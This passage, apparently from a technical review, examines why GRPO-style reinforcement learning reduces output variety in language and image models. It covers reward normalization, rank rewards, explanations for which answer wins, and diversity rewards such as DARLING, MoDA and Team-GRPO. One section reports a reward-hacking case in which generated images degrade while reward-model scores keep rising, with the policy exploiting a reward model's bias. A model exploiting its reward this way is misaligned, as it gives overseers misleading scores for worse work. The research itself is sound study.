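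| Model | Win rate on general requests, corrected for length | Win rate on creative writing | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |

Dropping the division improved quality on both tests, as one would expect if the division had been training the model partly on meaningless gaps. GRPO removed 3.20 distinct answers, and leaving out the division recovered 0.20 of them, or about 6%, so per-prompt normalization explains little of the loss of variety in this experiment.

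Each row is a single training run, and a difference of 0.20 could be partly chance, so the 6% is a rough figure. But the conclusion would change only if chance were hiding a very large effect. Other work also supports the conclusion. At a small β, the best policy narrows sharply without any division, and Dr. GRPO kept the least variety on d'Aliberti and colleagues' Python problems.

This is harder to reconcile with the calculation in which the division makes a near-tie collapse 100 times faster. Adam may have evened out most of the difference in speed. The runs may also have lasted long enough for both versions to finish narrowing, so that their speeds no longer mattered. Or the Athene model may give the answers scores that are further apart than those of the river and the weaver, so that few prompts were near-ties. Li and colleagues did not publish the score gaps between distinct answers,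 which would show whether near-ties were common.

The division had a much larger effect once the team added a reward for differing from the rest of the group. The model then gave 3.35 distinct answers with the division and 5.49 without it. So normalization may do more to weaken a remedy for narrowing than to cause the narrowing.

### Image generation and the "illusory advantage"

Researchers who train image generators have made the strongest case against the division. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev with a version of GRPO adapted to such models. The reward models gave very similar scores to the eight images for a prompt, perhaps partly because all eight started from the same random noise. The division made trivial differences in score look like substantial differences in quality, an effect Wang and colleagues call an "illusory advantage".

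The images deteriorated while the scores kept rising. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the colors became oversaturated and quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images slowly became unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores varied less within a group and its images deteriorated sooner, which fits the explanation, but two reward models are too few to establish a pattern.

As scores get closer together, the differences between them shrink along with their standard deviation, so the update does not grow without limit. For a group of eight, the advantages stay below 2.47. The paper's mathematical argument treats the differences as fixed, which is why it concludes that the size of the update is proportional to one over the standard deviation and explodes in a near-tie. The update is still too large for the information in the scores.

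Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with win rates. A model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues say win rates spread more widely than scores and so prevent the amplification. However, the method still divides the win rates by their standard deviation. If the comparisons put eight images in a strict order, the normalized advantages run from 1.43 for the best to −1.43 for the worst, even if the best and worst are almost the same. Any improvement must come from something else, such as more accurate comparisons or the limit on how far one extreme score can distort a group.

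One experiment in the paper separates these causes by converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, which changes only the form of the reward and keeps the reward model the same. The scores below measure how faithfully the images follow their prompts on UniGenBench, a test the researchers built.

| Training reward | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 61.30 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
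| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a model that compares pairs | 69.46 |

Converting the same scores to win rates accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84-point improvement, and the pairwise model accounts for the rest. In the sample images, the conversion alone considerably reduced the drift toward darkness, so the form of the reward seems to have mattered more for stability than for the size of the improvement. The pairwise model's result was also fairly robust to noise, since reversing each comparison with a probability of one in ten lowered the score only to 67.92.

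The paper does not measure how much the images for a prompt differ from one another, so none of this is direct evidence about variety. A drift toward one dark style on every prompt is a form of narrowing, but it looks more like a shared bias that the policy learned to exploit than an arbitrary choice between two good images.

### Ranks instead of scores

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, go further and use only the order of the responses. In their method, RLRR, a group with ranks from 1 (best) to $r_{\max}$ (worst) gets the rewards

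$$\text{reward}_i=\frac{r_{\max}-\text{rank}_i}{r_{\max}-1}.$$

In a group of eight, the normalized scores are 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0. The formula prevents an extreme score from dominating a group, which is the problem it was designed to solve. But it also magnifies near-ties, because the best response always leads the next by 1/7, however small the gap between their original scores.

The eight invented metaphors counted earlier show the difference. For a group containing the best response from each class, the third column lists the advantages GRPO with division computes from the scores, and the last column lists those it computes from the ranks.

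| Metaphor | Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.43 |
| Weaver | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Sculptor | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Pickpocket | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Candle | 0.81 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Tailor | 0.52 | −0.51 | −0.61 |
| A clumsy line | 0.40 | −0.75 | −1.02 |
| An off-topic proverb | −0.15 | −1.89 | −1.43 |

With scores, the river, the weaver and the sculptor get a similar push, and the proverb gets by far the strongest penalty. Clearly bad answers keep the standard deviation large, so even normalized scores treat the three best answers as nearly equal. With ranks, the river's lead over the weaver is five times as large as with scores, and the sculptor's advantage is less than half the river's. Ranking therefore creates a preference among near-ties in the groups where per-prompt normalization did little damage.

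RLRR did improve writing in Niu and colleagues' test. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and had a separate model score its responses on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks. Replacing one reward model's scores with ranks raised the result from 72.88 to 73.64, and doing the same with another raised it from 73.12 to 74.71. With a reward model that the team trained to rank several responses at once, the result was 81.33. As with the images, most of the gain came from changing the reward model, and much less from discarding the size of the gaps between scores. The team did not measure the variety of the responses.

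In a test on mathematics problems, ordering tied answers at random did not hurt accuracy compared with standard GRPO. The team ranked every correct solution above every incorrect one but shuffled the order within each class. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.3% with standard GRPO, 37.5% with the shuffled ranks, and 38.0% with the team's ranking model. The gain with shuffled ranks was about 70% of the gain with the ranking model.

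This may be partly due to a safeguard in the method that keeps the advantage of any correct solution from falling below −0.001. When all eight solutions in a group are correct, the ones the shuffle ranks highest become more probable, and the others are barely penalized. Standard GRPO would have made no update from such a group. Open-ended prompts have no checker to identify correct answers, so the safeguard can't be applied, and ranking penalizes the lower half of every group even when all eight answers are good.

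## Whether the winning answer is arbitrary

Normalization and ranking both turn a tiny lead in reward into a strong training signal, but neither explains why the river metaphor leads instead of the weaver. The cause could be chance, the reward model's quirks, or the metaphors the language model already tended to write before reinforcement learning. A developer who dislikes the result would need another training run, another reward model or another starting model, depending on the cause.

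### Three explanations and their predictions

The chance explanation holds that random sampling in small groups picks the winner, so runs that differ only in their random seed should end on different answers. Two tied answers that start out equally common would each win half the runs, and five runs would all agree only one time in 16. An uneven start makes this pattern harder to see. If sampling favors neither answer, an answer's average share over many runs stays where it began, so a river line that starts at 80% would win about 80% of the runs that end in complete collapse. Five such runs would all end on the river about a third of the time. A fair test therefore needs prompts on which the leading answers start out nearly equally common.

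Under the reward explanation, the shared bias and seed error in the scores determine which answer wins. Both are fixed for a given reward model, so runs against it should produce the same winner whatever their seeds, but a different reward model could produce a different one.

Under the habit explanation, the winning answer is the one the reference model already wrote most often, and training only enlarges its lead. Swapping the reward model should then not change the winner, as long as the scores nearly tie.

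The table shows what each explanation predicts for the winner when a developer repeats a run and changes one ingredient.

| Explanation | New random seed | New reward model | New reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Often changes | Often changes | Often changes |
| Reward model's preferences | Stays the same | May change | Stays the same |
| Reference model's habits | Stays the same | Stays the same | May change |

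Real runs can mix these causes, and the KL coefficient β affects how much each contributes. By the formula for the best policy, a tiny lead in reward can outweigh a strong preference in the reference model only when β is small. If the reference model wrote the river line 20 times as often as the weaver line, the weaver line would need a reward lead of about 0.3 to overtake it when β is 0.1, but only about 0.03 when β is 0.01.

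### Similarity within and between models

Comparing finished models tests this indirectly. Their developers used different seeds, reward models and starting points, so widespread agreement among the models would be hard to explain by chance in each run.

Jiang and colleagues also gave their 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, again drawing 50 responses from each model. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and scored a pair of responses near 1 when their lists pointed in nearly the same direction. The average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues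 did not establish the cause but suggested that developers might share data sources or train on text that other models wrote.

Two responses can have a similarity above 0.8 and still express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Of these pairs, 20% passed the 0.8 threshold when a language model labeled the ideas, and 32% did when a clustering algorithm separated them. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs passed it, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That is about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, and only this excess still supports the similarity finding. Some of the excess may come from shared style rather than shared ideas, because Jiang and colleagues compared responses from one model, while Schaeffer and colleagues drew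 on a pool of 43 models.

The labels for the time metaphor are more informative because they show which metaphor won. The river's 80.5% share comes from 750 responses by newer Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. Schaeffer and colleagues also labeled 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open-weight models, none of them in the newer pool, and found the river in 90.2%. With 50 responses per model, these totals are possible only if the river appeared in more than half the responses of at least 10 of the 15 newer models and at least 35 of the 43 older ones. If each of the 43 had settled on the river or a rival by a fair coin toss, the chance of 35 or more settling on the river would be about 2 in 100,000. Models from one family are not independent, so the true chance is higher, but a separate coin toss for each model is still a poor explanation for this prompt.

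The river was the most common metaphor in both pools. A sculptor came second in the newer responses, while a thief came second in the older ones with 4.5%, ahead of the weaver at 3.3%. Much of the long list of rarer metaphors is also due to format. In the newer pool, 132 responses, mostly from five models, offered several metaphors. Of the 617 that committed to one, 85.1% used the river.

Time is also an extreme topic. Across all twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses their labeler could classify. That idea was still a strong favorite, but about half of the responses used other ideas.

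People may well favor the river as heavily as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the image to Heraclitus and note that the models' preference for it could reflect either a collapse or a faithful copy of human writing. They collected a small set of human responses to check, but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The river was a familiar image in human writing long before any reward model scored it, which favors the habit explanation for this prompt.

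Puzzles have no famous answer, so the favorite solution depends on the model. d'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to color 128 graphs, eight times each. All 1,024 answers were valid, but they averaged only 1.16 distinct colorings per graph. Other models settled on other solutions, so mixing the responses of two models covered more solutions than either did alone. But finished models differ in their seeds, rewards and starting points all at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these made the difference.

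### Variety lost before reinforcement learning

If a model's habits decide which answer wins, the model must already have a clear favorite before reinforcement learning starts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety remained after each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of open models with a released checkpoint for each stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from summarization to story writing, and measured variety as the average embedding distance between responses.

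The Think and Instruct versions went through the same three stages with different data. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Direct preference optimization | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

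Almost all of the loss came before reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models, which skipped the two earlier stages, kept 93% of the base model's variety. But they did not improve much at open-ended writing. On story prompts they beat the base model in only about half of the comparisons, while the final Think and Instruct models won more than 97% and lost 63% of the variety.

The data for supervised fine-tuning seems to matter a lot. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and then trained on answers from a wider range of sources. This second round restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, and the Instruct version's 38% loss is what remained.

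Some of the lost responses were wrong. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of wrong answers from the narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers made up 83% of the loss on a test of following instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. None of these tasks resembles a request for a metaphor, where no checker can identify wrong answers.

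The stage-by-stage figures only partly support the habit explanation. They rely on embedding distances, which track ideas loosely, and they measure how much variety disappeared, not which answer won. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also used checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so no reward model was ranking nearly tied answers. GRPO against a reward model did reduce Li and colleagues' instruction-tuned model from five distinct answers to two. Even within Olmo 3, the averages have an exception in grade-school mathematics, where the Instruct model lost 37% of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning.

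Fortier and colleagues' sandwich experiment does name a winner. Their model already favored the river after fine-tuning, before any reward training took place.

The Olmo 3 data also suggests how an arbitrary preference could look stable across seeds. DeepSeek-R1, one of the Think version's two teachers, had itself gone through reinforcement learning with GRPO. If chance in sampling had led R1 to favor a phrase or image during that training, the student would have learned the same preference, and every later run from the student would share it.

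### When rewards and habits disagree

A reward that favors an uncommon answer makes it easier to separate the effect of the reward from the model's existing habits. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model toward each end and tracked which end it favored by default on questions it had not seen.

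Training toward either end of any of the six dimensions made that end dominate, even when the starting model had leaned the other way. This held for supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and RLHF, though Dierking and colleagues ran RLHF only on a Llama 3.1 model. The shift also appeared in answers that the models wrote in their own words. A consistent training signal can therefore reverse a model's existing habit, which the habit explanation alone would not predict.

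Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for near-ties. In the standard runs, every preference label favored the same side, so the signal was far stronger than a 51% preference for the river. And because each question had only two answer options, the RLHF runs computed the average reward exactly instead of sampling responses. This removed the main source of chance, which is the random variation in small groups of sampled responses. The experiment therefore shows the reward determining the outcome when its signal was strong and chance played little part.

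### Preferences that reward models inherit

The reward explanation leaves open where a reward model's fixed preferences come from. One of the two reward models gave its top score for the greatest thing ever to "love" and the other to "freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traces this difference to the language models the two were built from, Gemma and Llama.

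One study scored 263 words in ten open reward models, using 54 versions of a question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The ten highest-scoring words in the Gemma-based models included an average of five about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement in the Llama-based models.

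The same split appears in the language models themselves, before any reward training. To show this, Christian and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around. If reward training multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then any two language models imply a reward that would turn one into the other:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}.$$

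Raw log ratios exaggerate differences on words that neither model would write, so the team weighted each ratio by the average of the word's two probabilities. The implied reward for turning the small Gemma model into the small Llama model was highest for "Freedom" and second lowest for "Love", just above a formatting mark. They repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair.

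They also trained new reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then leveled off without closing. On a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

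A reward model often shares a base family with the policy it trains, so both may favor the same answer in a near-tie. Suppose a Llama policy writes "freedom" twice as often as "love", and a Llama reward model scores "freedom" 0.04 higher because it inherited the same preference. With β at 0.1, the best policy writes "freedom" three times as often as "love". A developer who swapped in another Llama-based reward model would probably see the same winner. If two reward models with the same base model favored different answers, that would be stronger evidence of arbitrary preferences than a disagreement between reward models with different base models.

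The evidence is limited because the study compares scores for single words, not policies trained on those scores. An achievement word that scores well may still never appear in training if the policy rarely generates it. Inheritance also cannot be the full explanation, because Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models often disagreed even though they shared an architecture and pretraining data.

### Runs that differ only in the seed

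Testing whether the winning answer is due to chance requires repeated runs, and few researchers publish them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, a 2026 study of political views, comes closest to such a test for language models.

That study ran five sequences of training methods on three language models, with three random seeds for each. The seeds changed the order of the training data, the starting values of the trainable weights and the sampling during GRPO, but not the data itself. Different seeds could still lead a model to different answers. Results also varied with the seed in supervised fine-tuning, which samples no responses, so small groups are not the only source of random variation. However, the study measured agreement with Democratic positions, so its results do not show whether a model's favorite answer to an open-ended prompt changed.

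*Why2Speak* (2026) illustrates how large seed effects can be. It compares two reward functions, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, on a measure called behavioral dependence, with three training runs for each. The accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The accuracy runs span 0.18, about three times the difference between the two averages, so a developer who ran each reward once could have found either one ahead. The same caution applies to single runs in general, including most of the experiments on variety, although the task here was not open-ended writing.

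The closest test for tied answers is Lochab and colleagues' simulation, where an output that started with about 41% of the probability on correct outputs won all five runs. If sampling noise favored no output, that would happen only about 1% of the time. Even a modest early lead decided the winner in the simulation, a result Sinha and colleagues also derive for equal rewards. Chance decided only when no output had a lead. However, the simulated policy had only 20 possible outputs, which makes it much simpler than a language model, and five runs are few.

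None of the sources consulted trains a language model several times against one reward model on open-ended prompts and reports which answer each run settled on, so the seed prediction is untested where it matters most for near-ties. For problems with checkable answers, d'Aliberti and colleagues may already have the data to test it, since they trained with five seeds in each setting. Their main results average over the seeds, but the same data could be used to measure how often two seeds settled on the same solution.

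## Training changes meant to keep several good answers

Adding a reward for variety to GRPO is a way to bring back the answers it discards, and it also tests whether those answers were as good as the one it kept. Quality should change little as they return if they were as good, and fall if they were worse.

### Multiplying quality by difference

Li and colleagues designed a method called DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning) to prevent the loss they had measured under GRPO. A classifier compares every pair of responses in a group and decides whether the two say the same thing. The reward of response $i$ is its quality score times the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning:

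$$r_i=q_i\times\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j).$$

Here $q_i$ is the reward model's score, $G$ is the group size, and $d$ is 1 if two answers differ in meaning and 0 if they mean the same thing. The classifier was trained on the human-labeled pairs behind NoveltyBench, but it accepts up to 8,192 tokens, while the benchmark's own classifier accepts only 512. DARLING then subtracts the group mean, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation.

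In the group of five river lines and three weaver lines, each river line differs from three of the other seven responses, and each weaver line differs from five. The rewards are 1.24 × 3/7 ≈ 0.53 for the river and 1.20 × 5/7 ≈ 0.86 for the weaver, so the update now favors the weaver. With four of each, the rewards are 0.71 and 0.69, so the river's is higher again. On average, these updates balance when the river's share is about 51%.

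The team used DARLING on the same two Llama models as GRPO, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. EQ-Bench, in the table, rates creative writing using Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments.

| Model and training | Win rate on general requests | EQ-Bench rating | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
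| 70B, before training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

At both sizes, DARLING kept the model's answers varied and scored higher on quality than GRPO, which suggests that many of the answers GRPO had discarded were no worse than those it kept. At 8B, 3.8 of the 6.4 points gained in quality on general requests came from leaving out the division. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING did slightly worse than GRPO (31.1% against 33.9%), but the difference was within the margin of error.

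The count of distinct answers favors DARLING because the classifier in its reward and the classifier in the benchmark learned from the same labels. *Forty Shades of Blue* retrained DARLING on another model, Qwen3-8B, and measured variety as the average distance between text embeddings. On NoveltyBench, variety rose from 0.224 to 0.335, while the benchmark's quality score fell from 4.58 to 4.00. The paper proposes a competing method and may not have tuned DARLING as carefully as its own, but the result supports the gain in variety more than the gain in quality.

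### A quality bar for each prompt

Multiplying quality by difference can favor a bad answer. Suppose a group has seven river lines that each score 1.24 and one clumsy line that scores 0.40. Each river line differs from only one other response, so its reward is 1.24 × 1/7 ≈ 0.18. The clumsy line differs from all the others, so it keeps its full 0.40. The group mean is 0.205, so the update makes the clumsy line more likely and the river lines less likely. As with inverse probability scaling, adding a constant to every score also changes the results.

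The method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, called MoDA, rewards difference only in responses that reach a minimum score for the prompt. Its reward, apart from some penalties, is

$$r_i=\mu\tanh\!\left(\frac{s_i-\tau}{\sigma}\right)+\lambda\,g_i\,d_i.$$

The reward model's score is $s_i$, and $\tau$ is a cut-off based on the scores of the starting model's five responses. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if $s_i\ge\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is the distance from the response to its nearest neighbor in the group. Because tanh flattens out for large values, a very high score counts for little more than a good one. The width $\sigma$ comes from the spread of the same five scores, and $\lambda$ is 100.

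Suppose the starting model's five metaphors score 0.93, 1.02, 1.16, 1.20 and 1.24, and the cut-off is the lowest score plus half the difference between the mean and the maximum. The cut-off is then 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.13 ≈ 1.00. The river, the weaver and the sculptor pass, but the clumsy line does not. The tolerance is about 0.25 below the best score, and it adjusts to each prompt and to the scale of each reward model.

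Above the cut-off, small score gaps have almost no effect. With $\mu$ at 1 and $\sigma$ at 0.18, the quality terms for the river and the weaver are 0.88 and 0.81. Because $\lambda$ is 100, a difference of 0.0013 in cosine similarity to the nearest neighbor outweighs that gap. Noise in the scores still matters at the cut-off, where a response can gain or lose its whole diversity reward, but a mistake there affects middling answers instead of the best ones.

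MoDA generates the six responses in a group under six roles, each set by an instruction such as "You are role 3" before the request. The roles matter less than the reward. A version trained with a single role scored 0.239 for variety on held-out open-ended prompts, close to the six-role version's 0.257. The next table is from the same comparisons on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy is the average over seven general tests, with a role in the prompt.

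| Training reward | Accuracy | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None (roles in the prompt only) | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Difference only | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality plus difference, weight 1 | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus difference, weight 10 | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality plus gated difference, weight 100 | 71.6% | 0.257 |

With a gate, a weight of 100 raised both accuracy and variety, whereas a weight of 10 without a gate ruined the model's answers. The comparison runs made two passes over the training data, and the main run made four. The main run reached a variety of 0.482, compared with 0.132 for the starting model, and its accuracy without a role rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

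Other results were weaker. On PreScience, a test of generating plausible future research papers, variety rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96. When the Qwen model reasoned before answering, variety on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The quality of the reward model limits how well a gate can work.

### Discarding comparisons that look like ties

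Another approach is to leave near-ties out of the training update. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, trained small models for role-play using a language-model judge that compares each pair of responses once in each order. A response wins if the judge picks it both times. If the judge's choice changes with the order, the algorithm treats the pair as tied and drops both responses from the update.

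The method also has a diversity reward, which the team tested by training with and without it. Before training, responses from the 3-billion-parameter model fell into an average of 3.28 clusters by meaning. After training, the average was 1.98 for GRPO with ordinary scores, 1.84 for the new method without its diversity reward, and 2.27 for the full method. Dropping unstable verdicts therefore did not preserve variety by itself. The judge may still have consistently favored the same kind of response, and the filter keeps consistent preferences, even slight ones.

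The diversity reward lowered the score for basic answer quality from 2.81 to 2.60. When the team kept this reward but replaced the pairwise verdicts with ordinary scores, the number of clusters rose to 7.67 and the score for staying in character fell from 4.99 to 4.22.

### How the group mean cancels a diversity bonus

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward to make updates less noisy without changing their average direction. This reasoning assumes that no response affects the rewards of the others in its group. A diversity bonus violates this assumption because a response that differs from the others raises their bonuses as well as its own.

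Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out the consequence. On average, GRPO credits a response with its own reward plus α times its effect on the rewards of the rest of the group, where

$$\alpha=-\frac{1}{G-1}.$$

α would have to be +1 for training to raise the group's average reward. GRPO's α is negative, so a response loses credit when it raises the others' rewards and gains credit by scoring higher than they do.

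For a bonus equal to the share of the other responses that differ, the loss follows from simple counting. Suppose that a new response raises its own bonus by one unit. Each of the other $G-1$ responses then gains $1/(G-1)$ of a unit, which adds up to one more, so the group gains two units. GRPO instead credits the response with its own unit minus the average gain of the others, or $1-1/(G-1)$. The fraction of the bonus that survives is

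$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{G-1}\right)=\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}.$$

This is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. It approaches one half as groups grow but never reaches it.

With two responses, the diversity bonus cancels completely. Suppose both have a quality of 0.8 and the reward is $q(1+2d)$, where $d$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two copies of one answer earn 0.8 each. The two rewards are equal in both cases, so every advantage is zero and the GRPO update doesn't favor different answers over copies.

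In a near-tie, the bonus speeds up the loss of the lower-scoring response it was meant to protect. If one response is the river line (1.24) and the other is the weaver line (1.20), their rewards are 3.72 and 3.60. The river line's advantage is 0.06, three times what it would be without the bonus.

Larger groups do much better on near-ties, as long as the bonus is large compared with the score gap. The table gives the river's share once training settles, using the formula that Gao and colleagues derive for a bonus of weight λ added to the score. These figures are for the case where only the river and the weaver are available, with no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation.

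| Bonus weight λ | Best policy for the group's reward | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, groups of 4 | GRPO, groups of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 52% | 53% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 73% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 70% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

When a bonus is added to the reward, a developer can compensate by multiplying the bonus's weight by 3 for groups of four or 7/3 for groups of eight, but no factor works for groups of two. DARLING instead multiplies quality by difference, and no factor corrects that kind of reward exactly at any group size, though the error can be small in larger groups. In calculations with graded quality and embedding distances, GRPO with the best weight reached 96% of the achievable group reward with groups of eight, 89% with four and 11% with two. The small error with groups of eight may be why DARLING kept so much variety at that size.

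### Crediting each response with its effect on the group

The correction that Gao and colleagues propose, Team-GRPO, asks how much the group's average reward would change if a response were missing:

$$A_k=G\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with }k}-\bar r_{\text{without }k}\big).$$

The average without response $k$ is computed by treating the remaining responses as a complete group and recalculating their bonuses. For example, suppose a group has three river lines and one weaver line, all with a quality of 1 and a bonus weight of 1. Each river line differs from one of its three companions and scores 4/3, while the weaver line differs from all three and scores 2, so the average is 1.5. Without the weaver line, no response earns a bonus and the average is 1, so the weaver line's advantage is 4 × (1.5 − 1) = 2. Without one of the river lines, the average rises to 5/3, so each river line has an advantage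 of about −0.67.

GRPO would give the same responses advantages of 0.5 and −0.17. Team-GRPO's advantages are four times as large, but it also enlarges differences in quality by a third, so the bonus counts three times as much relative to quality. The recalculation reuses distances the algorithm already has and needs no extra reward model calls.

In a group of two, removing one response leaves the other with nothing to differ from. In that case, Team-GRPO adds the two rewards and subtracts an estimate of the pair's usual total, based on the other response and the rest of the batch. If that estimate were 3.2 in the example with a quality of 0.8, two different answers would each get 4.8 − 3.2 = 1.6, and two copies would each get 1.6 − 3.2 = −1.6. The correction makes updates noisier, with a variance 1.1 to 2.1 times that of RLOO for groups of four or more.

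### Tests of the tournament effect

In the first test, Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, answered four-option prompts with a single letter, so researchers could read the policy exactly. The options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the bonus weight was 1.

| Training | Quality 1 | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.2 | Quality 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
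| GRPO, groups of 4 | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 79.7% | 20.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 53.8% | 28.7% | 13.5% | 4.0% |

All 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact formula ended close to its prediction, and the differences across the four options summed to at most 0.018. Raising the bonus weight to 5 did not change the result for GRPO with groups of two. Tripling the weight for groups of four moved GRPO almost exactly to Team-GRPO's distribution, as the theory predicts. These results strongly confirm the arithmetic, but choosing one of four letters is far simpler than writing a metaphor.

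The second test asked the same model to answer survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. A perfect policy would give each answer as often as that country's respondents did. The reward was twice the share of respondents who chose the answer, minus the share of the group's other responses that gave the same answer. With two samples per group, the second term is the same for both and cancels. GRPO then favors whichever answer more respondents chose, so if a population split 51 to 49, the trained model would always give the majority answer.

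On 510 unseen questions, the untrained model's answers had a squared error of 0.20 against the real distribution. GRPO with two samples raised the error to 0.49, and on about 97% of test items at least 90% of the model's samples agreed. Team-GRPO cut the error to 0.08. With groups of four or eight, GRPO's error was 0.18, still more than twice that of Team-GRPO. Poly-EPO, an existing method that scores sets of responses, matched Team-GRPO where it could run, so other unbiased estimates can also work.

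The third test is closest to ordinary open-ended requests. The team trained on 4,000 user prompts with the reward $q(1+2D)$, where $D$ is the average embedding distance to the other responses, then evaluated the models on NoveltyBench. Each figure for a trained model is an average over three seeds.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility | Quality of the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
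| Before training | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

With the same reward, Team-GRPO kept about as much variety as the model had at the start, while GRPO lost much of it. When Claude Sonnet 5.5, instead of the benchmark's classifier, grouped the responses to 100 of the prompts, the count for groups of two was 2.27 with GRPO and 4.36 with Team-GRPO. Asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes.

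Doubling the diversity weight from 1 to 2 lowered GRPO's count in groups of two from 3.19 to 2.65, which fits the calculation in which the bonus tripled the river's advantage. But the tournament effect arises only when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, so it cannot explain why GRPO narrowed the outputs of models trained on a reward model's scores alone.

### How diversity rewards go wrong

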